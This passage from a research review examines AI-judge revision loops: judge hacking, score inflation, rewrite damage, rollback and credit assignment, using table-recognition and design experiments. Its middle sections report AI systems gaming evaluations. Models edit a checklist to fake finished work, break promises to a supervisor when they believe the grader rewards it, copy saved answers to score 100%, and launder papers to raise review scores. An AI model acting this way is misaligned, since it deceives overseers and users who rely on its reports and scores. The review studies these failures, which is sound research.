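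Zhou attributes the error to anchoring, in which the judge starts from the answer in front of it and checks only whether it looks right. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong maths answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. Writing an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem, and on the coding task it made the smallest judge slightly worse. It also has no obvious equivalent for an essay or a web page, where many answers can be good.

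Nor is the inflation inevitable. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in three of five runs.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested separate judges that stayed fixed while a small model learned from their verdicts. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, after 150 training steps:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
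|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

By the end of training, the smallest of these judges accepted every answer the model gave, but fewer than one in ten were correct. With an answer key as the reward, the same model finished with 32% of its answers correct, so the training method alone doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy. But accuracy did not clearly improve with the answer key either, so the flat accuracy with the largest judge doesn't show that this judge kept the model from improving.

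These experiments give some evidence on whether using a different model as the judge helps, which the essay study left open. When Zhou trained a Qwen model with a Llama judge, the gap was about 0.40, compared with 0.74 when the model judged itself. Part of the difference may have come from Llama being a stricter judge to begin with, rather than from its being a different model.

### When a second judge agrees

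Researchers sometimes use a second AI judge to check whether a gain is real. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an agent that revised 30 scientific papers using comments from an AI reviewer. The average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revisions. A different AI reviewer also gave the revised papers higher scores. *AppliedScientist* presents this as evidence of genuine improvement.

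The agreement rules out a quirk of a single reviewer, but both reviewers could share a weakness. In Zhou's experiment, judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. For scientific papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. It also describes "paper laundering", in which a model raises a paper's AI review scores by rewriting the text without improving the science. The 6.53 average is probably also somewhat inflated by the winner's curse, because it uses the best-scoring version of each paper.

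Some of the gain in *AppliedScientist* may still be real. The agent could run code and design new experiments as well as edit the text, and its papers improved much less without the reviewer's comments. Human reviewers would need to compare the original and revised papers to establish how much they improved.

*Vibe Patenting* (2026) shows how much a judge's score can rise without the judge's feedback. A model drafted patents for nine inventions and revised them over four rounds. For the quicker version of the model, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the judge's comments and to 6.33 with only a general request to revise, so about 70% of the rise did not depend on the comments. For the version that reasoned longer, the share was about half. *Vibe Patenting* warns that higher scores from the judge may not mean equal gains in the opinion of professionals. The judge scored the quality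 of the figures an average of 2.61 points higher than a patent attorney did, though this gap matters to the revision loop only if it grows with each revision.

A gain is easier to trust when the loop is short. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested a single revision on medical questions, and a separate AI grader scored the revised answers higher in all eight settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. This result still relies on an AI grader, but it is consistent with the essay experiment, where people often saw improvement in the first rewrite even if later ones added nothing.

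### Whether newer models are more prone to it

The result was milder when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as both judge and author, which suggests that better models are less prone to inflated scores, a possibility Pan and colleagues also raise. The experiment shows only the combined effect of changing both roles. A better judge should be harder to mislead, but a better author may be more able to find the judge's weaknesses.

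Within each model family that Wang tested, the larger judge was misled less. Across all pairings of judge and model, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were also misled less by the end. These results are encouraging, but all the models were small by 2026 standards, and even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues gave OpenAI models tasks that they could complete only by cheating. In one, a model had to edit a checklist to make it look as if it had done work that it hadn't. After each failed attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better, and tried again with the history in its prompt. GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of runs with reflection. The model that cheated most did so in 97% of runs with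 reflection, and the more capable models generally cheated more often and after fewer attempts.

This is very close to a revision loop, since the weights stayed fixed and only the prompt changed. However, McKee-Reid and colleagues chose tasks with no honest way to get a high reward. An agent revising an essay can usually raise its score by improving the essay, so the same models might cheat much less in an ordinary loop.

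*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training makes a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

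In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, on average, in harmless choices of coding style, where the late version was more likely to follow the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. The two versions differed much less when the choice was between users and leadership, with no grader involved.

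So an agent in a revision loop may already be inclined to work out what the judge rewards, even before it sees a score. But the models in this experiment had no scores to respond to and made no series of revisions, and the tests were mostly short coding tasks. The evidence also comes from a single training run, on versions of o3 that had not had safety training. It shows a tendency that could make proxy overshoot worse, but not how often overshoot happens.

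The GPT-4 result has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It comes from a real revision loop in which people graded every version, but it covers only one kind of writing and models that are several generations old. The two findings are compatible, because a model could be a more reliable judge than its predecessors and also more likely, as an agent, to tailor its work to its judge.

This also happens with newer models. The optimiser that learned which words raised the judge's score used a frontier model released in 2026. In another case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found saved answers to a set of 47 contract cases and copied them, scoring 100%. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%.

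Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the essay experiment with old and new authors paired with old and new judges, and having people grade every round. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test with current models.

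## Weak judge signals and damage caused by rewriting itself

Rewriting can make an output worse even if the agent never tries to raise the judge's score. If rewriting itself causes a decline, smaller steps won't reliably prevent it, and a better judge helps only if it detects the damage. Kim's July 2026 study of table recognition tested this explanation most directly, and also tested whether a judge could pick out the best version of a table.

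### The table-recognition loop

Kim used 476 tables from FinTabNet, which come from the annual reports of large US companies, and 272 from OmniDocBench, whose documents range from academic papers to handwritten notes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, turned a picture of each table into HTML and then revised the HTML seven times. The same model, acting as the judge, compared the picture with the latest HTML, listed up to five errors and gave a score from 0 to 100. The model did not have access to the correct HTML in either role.

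After each run, Kim used the correct HTML to calculate true quality with a measure called TEDS, short for tree-edit-distance-based similarity. An HTML table has the structure of a tree, in which the table branches into rows and the rows into cells. TEDS depends on how many edits it takes to turn the output's tree into the correct one:

TEDS = 1 − (edit distance ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree)

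A perfect copy scores 1. If the larger tree has 50 nodes and the output is five full edits away, it scores 0.9.

| | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, first to last version | −0.020 (0.792 to 0.772) | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Tables that improved | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that lost more than 0.10 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Average gain from always picking the best version | +0.019 | +0.026 |

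The average on OmniDocBench stayed flat because gains and losses almost cancelled out. On FinTabNet, 44% of the decline came with the first revision. A loop that overshoots normally improves the output before making it worse, unless it starts at the peak. Many of these tables started close to the peak, since even perfect selection among the eight versions would have gained only 0.019.

Some of the damage seems to come from incorrect feedback by the judge. In one FinTabNet table, the first version had a section label in an ordinary cell, as the correct HTML did. The judge's feedback was that this obscured the hierarchy, so the agent turned the label into a header across the full width of the table, and TEDS fell. Kim examined 48 of the judge's comments. In the tables with the largest losses, 12 of 13 comments contradicted the correct HTML, while in the tables that improved, 8 of 13 identified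 real errors.

A person reading that table might not mind the wide header. Much of the conflict was between two reasonable ways of writing a table, and nobody asked people which they preferred. Kim points out that a structure-only version of TEDS also fell in these examples, but that version compares the output with the same correct HTML, so it would also penalise a harmless change of convention.

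### The loop without the judge's comments

On the 99 tables that both runs completed, the average loss was 0.012 with or without the judge's comments. The agent made far fewer changes without the comments, but each change was about as likely to do harm, with about 43% of changes lowering TEDS in both runs.

The comments still affected individual tables. With comments, the loop did 0.030 better than without them on the quarter of tables with the worst first versions, but 0.020 worse on the quarter with the best. Each group had only about 25 tables, but the pattern makes sense because a poor table has more real errors for a judge to find.

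Kim then ran two loops without comments, both starting from the same stored first versions. One asked the agent to improve the table's overall fidelity. The other also told it to treat the previous HTML as the default answer and change it only where the picture clearly showed a mistake. With this instruction, the number of FinTabNet tables that lost more than 0.10 fell from 17 of 476 to 4. On OmniDocBench it fell from 6 of 272 to 2, which could be chance. The instruction did not raise average quality. Kim concludes that an open-ended request to improve can lead a model to rewrite correct structure into a form favoured by its training.

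An earlier experiment on 99 FinTabNet tables combined the instruction with the judge's comments. These are the shares of tables with severe losses:

| | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to preserve structure | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| Instruction to preserve structure | 12.1% | 1.0% |

The instruction gave no protection when the agent also received comments. Kim treats this result as exploratory, partly because some conditions produced more unreadable outputs than others. If the result holds, a judge can push an agent to change things its instructions tell it to leave alone.

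The average decline is the least certain finding. In later reruns without the instruction, the average change was 0.0000 and +0.0007 instead of −0.0122. Kim could not establish why, though requests had gone through two different serving systems. The larger run without comments also lost only 0.003 on FinTabNet, compared with 0.020 in the original loop with comments. Because averages shifted between runs for unknown reasons, this gap is not good evidence that the comments caused most of the harm, which would contradict the 99-table result. Kim therefore relies only on the comparison of severe losses from the same starting versions, which supports the narrower claim that rewriting can ruin a table without a judge's comments and that a cautious instruction prevents much of this damage.

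### Damage from rewriting in other tasks

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage with no judge in the loop. They asked a model to transform a document and then undo the change, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again, so a perfect model would end up with the original. After ten such round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 96.8% left after one round trip and 80.9% after ten.

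The losses came from a few severe errors. They depended on the type of document, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code almost perfectly. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with editing tools did slightly worse than when they had no tools, even though the tools let them edit part of a file instead of writing it all out again. The tasks in the study were much more demanding than a typical revision because each one restructured the whole document. Newer models may also lose less.

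Repeated rewriting seems to damage fine details first. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had a model rephrase medical notes five times in a row. The notes became steadily less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, but remained just as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), texts became increasingly more certain in tone than their source over five rewrites. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

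A judge can easily miss such changes. Laban and colleagues tested general-purpose similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, and found that these explained at most 25% of the variance in the team's own detailed measure of damage. In the table loop, some badly damaged tables kept a perfect score.

Rewriting is sometimes harmless. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 refine 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times. Every abstract settled into a nearly stable form, apparently without losing technical meaning. An abstract is short and has no strict format to break, and a model that has stopped making real changes does no further damage. Even in Kim's loop, all eight versions were identical for 21% of the FinTabNet tables.

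In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story about a lorry driver fined for dropping a load of slabs ended up describing a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. More restrictive prompts and less random sampling reduced this drift but did not eliminate it.

### Headroom

If each rewrite can both repair and break things, its net effect should depend on how much needs repair. Headroom is the gap between the first output and the best one the loop could have produced, which Kim estimated from the best of the eight versions. To see how it affects the result, Kim kept the judge fixed and compared six models as the agent on about 100 tables each:

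| Agent | TEDS of first version | Headroom | Change over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.568 | 0.128 | +0.092 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.717 | 0.051 | +0.002 (not significant) |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.776 | 0.047 | −0.015 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.783 | 0.022 | −0.010 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.788 | 0.027 | −0.012 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.856 | 0.018 | −0.064 |

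The same kind of loop greatly improved the weakest first versions and damaged the strongest. The rank correlation between headroom and the change was 0.77, but it comes from only six models. It is also partly circular, because the last version is one of the eight used to measure headroom, so the headroom is always at least as large as the final gain. The quality of the first version avoids this problem and shows nearly the same pattern.

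The gains from self-revision can run out quickly. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested repeated self-revision on a reasoning benchmark and found that its benefit for getting the right answer levelled off immediately. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) let models refine their reasoning three times. One model's accuracy on competition maths rose from 48.0% to 51.3% in two rounds and then stopped rising. Its accuracy on open-ended general questions fell from 51.7% to 48.2%. The researchers suspect that an unreliable AI grader explains the weaker results on open-ended questions, but the pattern would also fit damage from rewriting.

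### Why a good grader can fail to rank versions

A loop could recover from bad rewrites if the judge reliably recognised the best version, but this is difficult because successive versions are usually very similar. Suppose a judge's scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100, and one version is truly 1 point better than another. The judge will score the better version higher only about 56% of the time. If the same judge compares two systems on 200 tasks, with the same 1-point difference on each, averaging reduces the noise and the better system scores higher about 98% of the time.

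*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, shows this limit even with scores averaged over 200 cases. The uncertainty from its judge was small compared with the difference between the best and worst models, but about as large as that between models ranked next to each other.

Agreement with reference scores across many prompts can also hide a judge's weakness at comparing answers to the same prompt, as it did when Landesberg's judge chose among four answers. In that data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. Knowing which prompts produce poor answers does not help a revision loop choose between versions, because every version answers the same prompt.

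The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the test, the judge's overall correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the available gain from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at separating good answers from slightly better ones. A developer who validates a judge on a mixture of terrible and excellent drafts may learn little about how it will perform in the later rounds of a loop.

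Ties are another obstacle. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and in 99% of cases at least two answers shared the top score. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.74. In Kim's loop, about 80% of the FinTabNet scores were 95 or higher. The judge gave both outputs the same score in 49% of pairs of different outputs, and in 42% of pairs whose TEDS differed by at least 0.05.

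Fewer ties did not solve the problem. Kim had GPT-5.4 rescore the versions of 75 tables. It tied on only 13% of the pairs, but its scores had almost no correlation with TEDS. The original judge's rankings were also unstable. When it scored the same outputs three times, all three scores matched in 69% of cases. Kendall's W, which is 1 when repeated rankings agree completely, was 0.36. Three unrelated rankings would average about 0.33, although the many ties make this a rough comparison.

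The amount of noise varies widely between judges and tasks. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a benchmark of chatbot conversations gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs for 94% of items. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that essay judges could be highly consistent and still be wrong in a direction specific to each judge. Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise but not this bias.

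Stronger judges did better in Landesberg's tests. GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the available gain, compared with 19% for the older Llama-3.3-70B. But GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus did not help with the tables, perhaps because even a more capable judge can prefer a table layout that differs from the one in the correct HTML.

### Direct comparisons and acceptance margins

Asking a judge which of two answers is better forces it to break ties. In Landesberg's test, this raised the share of the gain to 61%, but 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the test easier. When the judge compared every pair among four answers, direct comparison did worse than ordinary scoring. It achieved 12% of the gain instead of 26% with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and 69% instead of 80% with GPT-5, though those tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. In the table experiment, direct comparisons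 picked the version with the higher TEDS 48% to 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

Another option is to accept a revision only if it beats the current version's score by a clear margin. Kim applied this rule to the stored versions, so it could not influence what the agent wrote next:

| Required rise in score | FinTabNet: change from first version | FinTabNet: tables replaced (of 476) | OmniDocBench: change from first version | OmniDocBench: tables replaced (of 272) |
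|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.018 | 302 | +0.005 | 124 |
| 20 | −0.002 | 12 | +0.012 | 27 |
| 40 | −0.001 | 5 | +0.009 | 15 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | +0.0001 | 2 |
| 80 or 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A margin of 0 accepts ties, so it keeps the latest of the top-scoring versions. Keeping the earliest instead would have reduced the FinTabNet loss from 0.018 to 0.006. Most of that difference comes from breaking ties in favour of earlier versions in a loop where quality tends to decline.

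On FinTabNet, no margin did better than keeping the first version, and the only margins that avoided a loss accepted no revisions. On OmniDocBench, a margin of 20 achieved 45% of the possible gain, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results. A developer without the correct answers would not know which dataset their own task resembled.

### Six rounds of improving a judge

Developers can also try to fix the judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of this for a judge that rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5:

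| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches with the reference | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

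Only the last change clearly helped, and it did not alter the rubric's wording. The proposed reason is that a judge that scores first will write its explanation to justify the score. If it has to explain first, the explanation can influence the score.

The evidence for this is weak, because the best round beat the original by only three of 54 directories in a single run. The percentages correspond to 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 exact matches. People scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the rest. Landesberg found that asking a judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%. Kim's judge listed errors before giving a score and still couldn't rank the tables.

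Kim also tried a stricter prompt that warned the judge that earlier scores had been too high and told it to use the whole scale. With this prompt, the share of scores at 95 or above rose from 80% to 89%. Agreement with TEDS improved slightly but remained very weak.

### What a control needs to match

A falling quality curve does not by itself prove over-optimisation. A comparison run without feedback can show whether over-optimisation caused the fall only if it has the same number of rewrites. For example, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared a second revision that used feedback with a second revision that did not. Comparing the revision that used feedback with an answer revised only once would have mixed the effect of the feedback with the effect of another rewrite.

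Both runs should also start from the same first version, and the developer should repeat them, since the average decline in the table experiment disappeared in later runs. The cause may be either the judge's feedback or the rewriting itself. In Kumar and colleagues' loop, it was the uninformed judge's feedback.

Feedback can harm some outputs even when the average decline is similar with and without it, because it can help other outputs enough to cancel out the harm. This appeared to happen with the tables. Comparing the two runs table by table can reveal the effect, and may suggest a better option than turning the judge off for everything, such as sending only the weakest first versions through the loop.

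## When a loop recovers from overshoot and when it does not

An agent that has gone too far can use rollback, which means returning to an earlier, better-scoring version and continuing from there. Take the agent that enlarged its steps on the example curve. It visited x = 1, 2.5 and 4.75, then jumped to 8.125, well past the best design at x = 5. These are the scores it would get from an accurate judge and from the judge that adds two points per unit of boldness:

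| x | True quality Q | Score if J = Q | Score if J = Q + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 4.75 | 9.98 | 9.98 | 19.5 |
| 8.125 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 22.3 |

With the accurate judge, the agent goes back to 4.75 and recovers almost all of the lost quality. With the other judge, 8.125 scores highest, so the agent keeps a design of quality 6.1. Rollback by judge score therefore corrects step overshoot but can preserve proxy overshoot.

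### What recovery requires

Rollback can still work when the judge is somewhat wrong. On these curves, the judge always gives the higher score to whichever of two versions is closer to its peak. The midpoint between 4.75 and 8.125 is about 6.44, so the agent makes the right choice as long as the judge's peak is below that. Rollback therefore works with a judge that adds one point per unit of boldness, which puts its peak at 6.25, but fails with one that adds two points per unit, which puts its peak at 7.5.

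Going back is only half of a recovery. If the agent repeats its last step from 4.75, it lands on 8.125 again. Suppose that it halves the step after every failure instead:

| Revision after the rollback | Step | x | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 6.44 | 9.17 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 5.59 | 9.86 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 5.17 | 9.99 |

The agent needs three more revisions to beat its saved version, and the improvement is only about 0.01. If the run ends before then, the user loses almost nothing, as long as the system delivers the saved version instead of the last one.

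A noisy judge is more likely to miss small mistakes than large ones. If its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, it will still rank 4.75 above 8.125 more than 99% of the time, but it will rank the slightly worse 5.59 above 4.75 about 47% of the time. In the table-recognition loop, where successive versions were very similar, Kim found that returning to the version the judge scored highest captured at most 28% of the possible gain, even on OmniDocBench.

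An agent can get back to a good version if its score falls far enough to stand out from the noise, the system has kept the good version, and the judge's score peaks close enough to the true best design. To improve on that version, the agent also needs revisions left and a way to tell which of its changes did the harm. This last requirement doesn't arise when there is only one parameter to change, but it causes much of the trouble in real loops.

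Lock-in can happen even without a biased judge. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different Zhou from the school maths experiment) had Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly revise the software of agents that move around simulated buildings or handle objects. The score was the share of a fixed set of tasks that the agent completed, and each search returned its best-scoring version. In one search, that version beat the original by 4.0 percentage points on the scoring tasks but did 9.0 points worse on new ones (18.7% against 27.7%). The score was accurate but covered too few tasks. In another search, the winning version used information from the evaluator that a real agent would not have. Returning the best-scoring version preserved the fault in both cases.

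### Two recoveries in the phone-stand runs

Two of the phone-stand runs recovered from bad revisions. One was run C, where the agent had kept raising the filter radius after its first success. In the last revision it cut the radius, and the score rose again. The thinnest strut in this table is a rough estimate, made in the same way as for run B:

| Version | Filter radius (elements) | Elements along the length | Thinnest strut (mm) | Penalty p | Volume fraction f | Judge's score |
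|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 128 | 3.8 | 3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Revision 1 | 3 | 128 | 5.6 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Revision 2 | 3.5 | 160 | 5.3 | 5 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Revision 3 | 3.75 | 256 | 3.5 | 6 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Revision 4 | 2.5 | 512 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.05 | High |

Before the last revision, the agent looked back at revision 1 and blamed the decline on the radius, and Stewart and colleagues agree.

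The diagnosis is doubtful, however, because the solver measures the radius in elements and the agent was making the elements smaller. In millimetres, the minimum thickness fell between revision 1 and revision 3, while the score was dropping. An effectively finer filter would not obviously make the branches disappear. The volume fraction fits the scores better, because it rose when the score first fell and was lowest when the score recovered. In that last revision, the agent also raised the penalty, and the finer mesh did more than the smaller radius to allow thin members. The judge's score did recover, but this doesn't show that the agent had found the cause.

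None of the settings in the table returned to its revision 1 value, and the penalty and the mesh moved further from theirs, so this was not a strict rollback either. The final penalty and volume fraction were close to those of run B's revision 2, which tied for the best score in that run. The agent may simply have reached a combination that suits this task.

Run E's score fell much further, from 4 to 1, when the agent responded to a plateau by making six changes at once. The judge described the result as almost a solid shell. For the final revision, the agent went back to an earlier configuration and concluded that less material gave better results. The new stand branched even more than the earlier ones.

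The fall in run E was large enough to show up even in this unreliable judge's scores, and the agent corrected it in the next revision. In run C, where the fall was a single point, the correction took two revisions. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this difference if large falls are easier to act on.

The agent's prompt named the best-scoring version to build on, so the agent did not have to come up with the idea of going back. Stewart and colleagues consider this a useful safeguard because the agents usually kept track of the current design and the goal but often lost track of what had worked earlier and why. Some claimed to be using lessons from previous revisions but gave only general remarks about the solver.

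In one of the beam runs, the first revisions gave the beam overly thick branches. By revision 3, the agent had more or less returned to the original design and corrected its changes, and the score reached 4, the highest in that run. The agent could not have returned to the original design if the loop had stored only its revisions.

### Working out which change mattered

Credit assignment means working out which of several changes moved the score. An agent can undo a bad revision without it. In run E, returning to an earlier configuration restored the branches, whichever of the six changes had caused their loss. But an agent needs credit assignment to keep the good changes and drop the bad ones. Six changes can be kept or dropped in 64 combinations. Even testing each change alone would have taken six more solves, and run E had one revision left.

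One of the six changes, halving the Young's modulus, which sets the stiffness of the material, could not have helped or hurt. The agent said that this promotes thinner members, but as Stewart and colleagues explain, it scales the stiffness of every element by the same factor. The structure deforms twice as much under the load, but the best arrangement of material stays the same. The modulus was still halved in the final revision, which succeeded, so the scores would not have corrected the agent's belief.

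The effect of a change can also depend on the other settings. In phone-stand run D, from the failed group, the agent asked for a different optimisation method inside the solver. That method was unavailable, so the system substituted another, and the judge marked the result down as too simple. The agent switched back, but in revision 3 it tried the substitute again, this time with much less material, and got the highest score of the run. An agent that had recorded the method as a failure would have missed this higher-scoring design. The designer still didn't think any of the run's stands met the request.

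Testing changes separately can show that most of them were not needed. One of the searches by Zhou and colleagues improved a navigation agent by 5.6 percentage points on new tasks. When the researchers added each change to the original agent by itself, one change improved it by 5.7 points, by making the agent tolerate small differences in height and describing directions more clearly. The other changes in this search and a similar one altered the score by between −3.6 and +0.3 points. The searches had kept changes that did nothing or did harm because they belonged to a version that scored well overall. The optimising models had access to the records of individual tasks throughout, but used them only partly.

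*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports a similar result for the instructions given to a small agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. Of four sections of instructions, one raised the success rate by 11.9 percentage points when the researchers added it alone. The other three added 4.4 points between them, and none had a statistically significant effect. The useful section included an instruction not to repeat an action that had just done nothing. This kind of test works when the changes are separable, meaning that each can be switched on or off and has much the same effect whatever the others are. Sections of a prompt are often nearly separable, but a volume fraction and a mesh size are not, because a finer mesh allows thin members and so changes the minimum amount of material needed.

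More detailed measurements can help in some of the same ways. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents write key-value stores, simple databases that look up each value by its key. When the agents saw only the overall speed, they ran out of obvious improvements after 8 to 12 iterations and then searched more or less at random. In one comparison with 8 GB of memory, the store produced this way handled 0.57 million operations per second, compared with 2.14 million when the agents also saw measurements such as how often the store found data in memory and how long its threads waited for each other.

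These measurements also helped the agents recover in one 50-iteration run. At iteration 20, the agents enlarged a memory buffer and the store's speed collapsed. The model that reviewed the results traced the collapse to data waiting in memory to be written to disk, which counted against the store's memory limit. The agents then added a routine that wrote this data to disk and removed it from memory, which became one of the two main reasons for the final store's speed. Rolling back the buffer change would have restored the speed but would not have led to this improvement.

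### Runs that did not recover

In four of the ten phone-stand runs, no version met the designer's request. Some of these agents kept revising in a bad direction, reasoning that they had not gone far enough. In one run, the agent added material in the first revision, expecting it to spread into branches, and then kept adding more.

An agent can't correct this mistake from a low score alone. On the example curve, quality is 3.6 at both x = 1 and x = 9, so an agent that sees only this score can't tell whether to raise or lower x. It has to compare versions and notice that the score fell as x rose. The phone-stand prompt made this harder, because an agent that had oversimplified its structure by adding material could have read the instruction to be more aggressive as a reason to add more. Rollback would not have helped such a run either, because there was no good version to go back to. The agent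 could only have returned to the start and tried another direction.

In one of the failed beam runs, the agent didn't work out until the last revision that using less material would give a more skeletal structure, and it then removed too little. It had hardly entered the useful region when the run ended, so it failed without overshooting. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the run might have succeeded with more revisions.

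Another agent planned to raise the penalty gradually during each solve, but the system could not do this. The solver ran without the schedule, and the structures showed little or no branching. The agent never realised that its plan had not been applied, so it learned from a history that placed a reasonable plan next to a poor result that the plan had not produced. A record of the settings that the solver actually used would have prevented this, if the agent had checked it.

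Run B is a milder case. The agent had no revisions left after the overshoot, but the system chose the best-scoring version for printing, using its usual rule to break ties. It would therefore have printed revision 3, and the user would not have received the over-optimised version.

### What the ablation can show

Stewart and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what they contributed. The agent received the task and the list of settings, but no images, no history of earlier revisions and no stored settings. Only 1 of 10 phone-stand runs produced a design that met the request, compared with 6 of 10 for the full system. The average judge score fell from about 3.0 to 2.7 over the revisions, whereas it had risen with the full system. If the missing information made no difference, a gap at least this large in the number of successful runs would still appear in about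 6% of experiments of this size.

The feedback probably helped, but the ablation removed all of it at once, so it doesn't show which part mattered. The agent may have needed to see the stand, know its current settings, read the judge's comments or compare several past versions. The result also doesn't show that the agent learned from the judge, since an agent with the pictures and settings but no scores might have done just as well.

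It isn't direct evidence about recovery either, because a run that found a good stand in revision 1 and then spoiled it would count as a success, just like run E. A better test would start every run from the same overshot design and vary whether the agent sees the earlier versions, their scores, or both.

Nie and colleagues varied one kind of information at a time and found that giving a model more of it did not always improve the revisions. In eight Atari games, a model revised a game-playing program after seeing either a single move or a longer stretch of play. The longer record gave better results in four games and worse results in the other four. In another experiment, a model revised the software around a coding agent after seeing 10%, 50% or all of each record of the agent's work. With one starting program and five tasks per update, the revised agent solved 7, 12 and 6 of 15 test tasks,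 respectively. With so few tasks, some of this difference may be chance.

These records cover what happened within an attempt, whereas the phone-stand history covered earlier versions of the design. Song and colleagues tested a history of earlier versions and found that performance dropped when the prompt kept only the last three attempts.

### Stopping at the first rejected revision

A loop can also guard against overshoot by checking each revision. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) built a loop in which one model rewrites an answer and then compares the new version with the old one. If the model picks the new version, the loop continues from there, up to a limit of ten rounds. Otherwise the loop stops and keeps the old version.

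To test whether the check mattered, the researchers compared this loop with one that kept rewriting without it. GPT-4, judging the final answers, had no clear preference after one or two rounds, but with more rounds it preferred the checked loop's answers in up to 72.5% of cases. The fifth rewrite beat the second 81% of the time in the checked loop but only 33% of the time in the unchecked loop, which suggests that the unchecked loop's answers got worse in later rounds.

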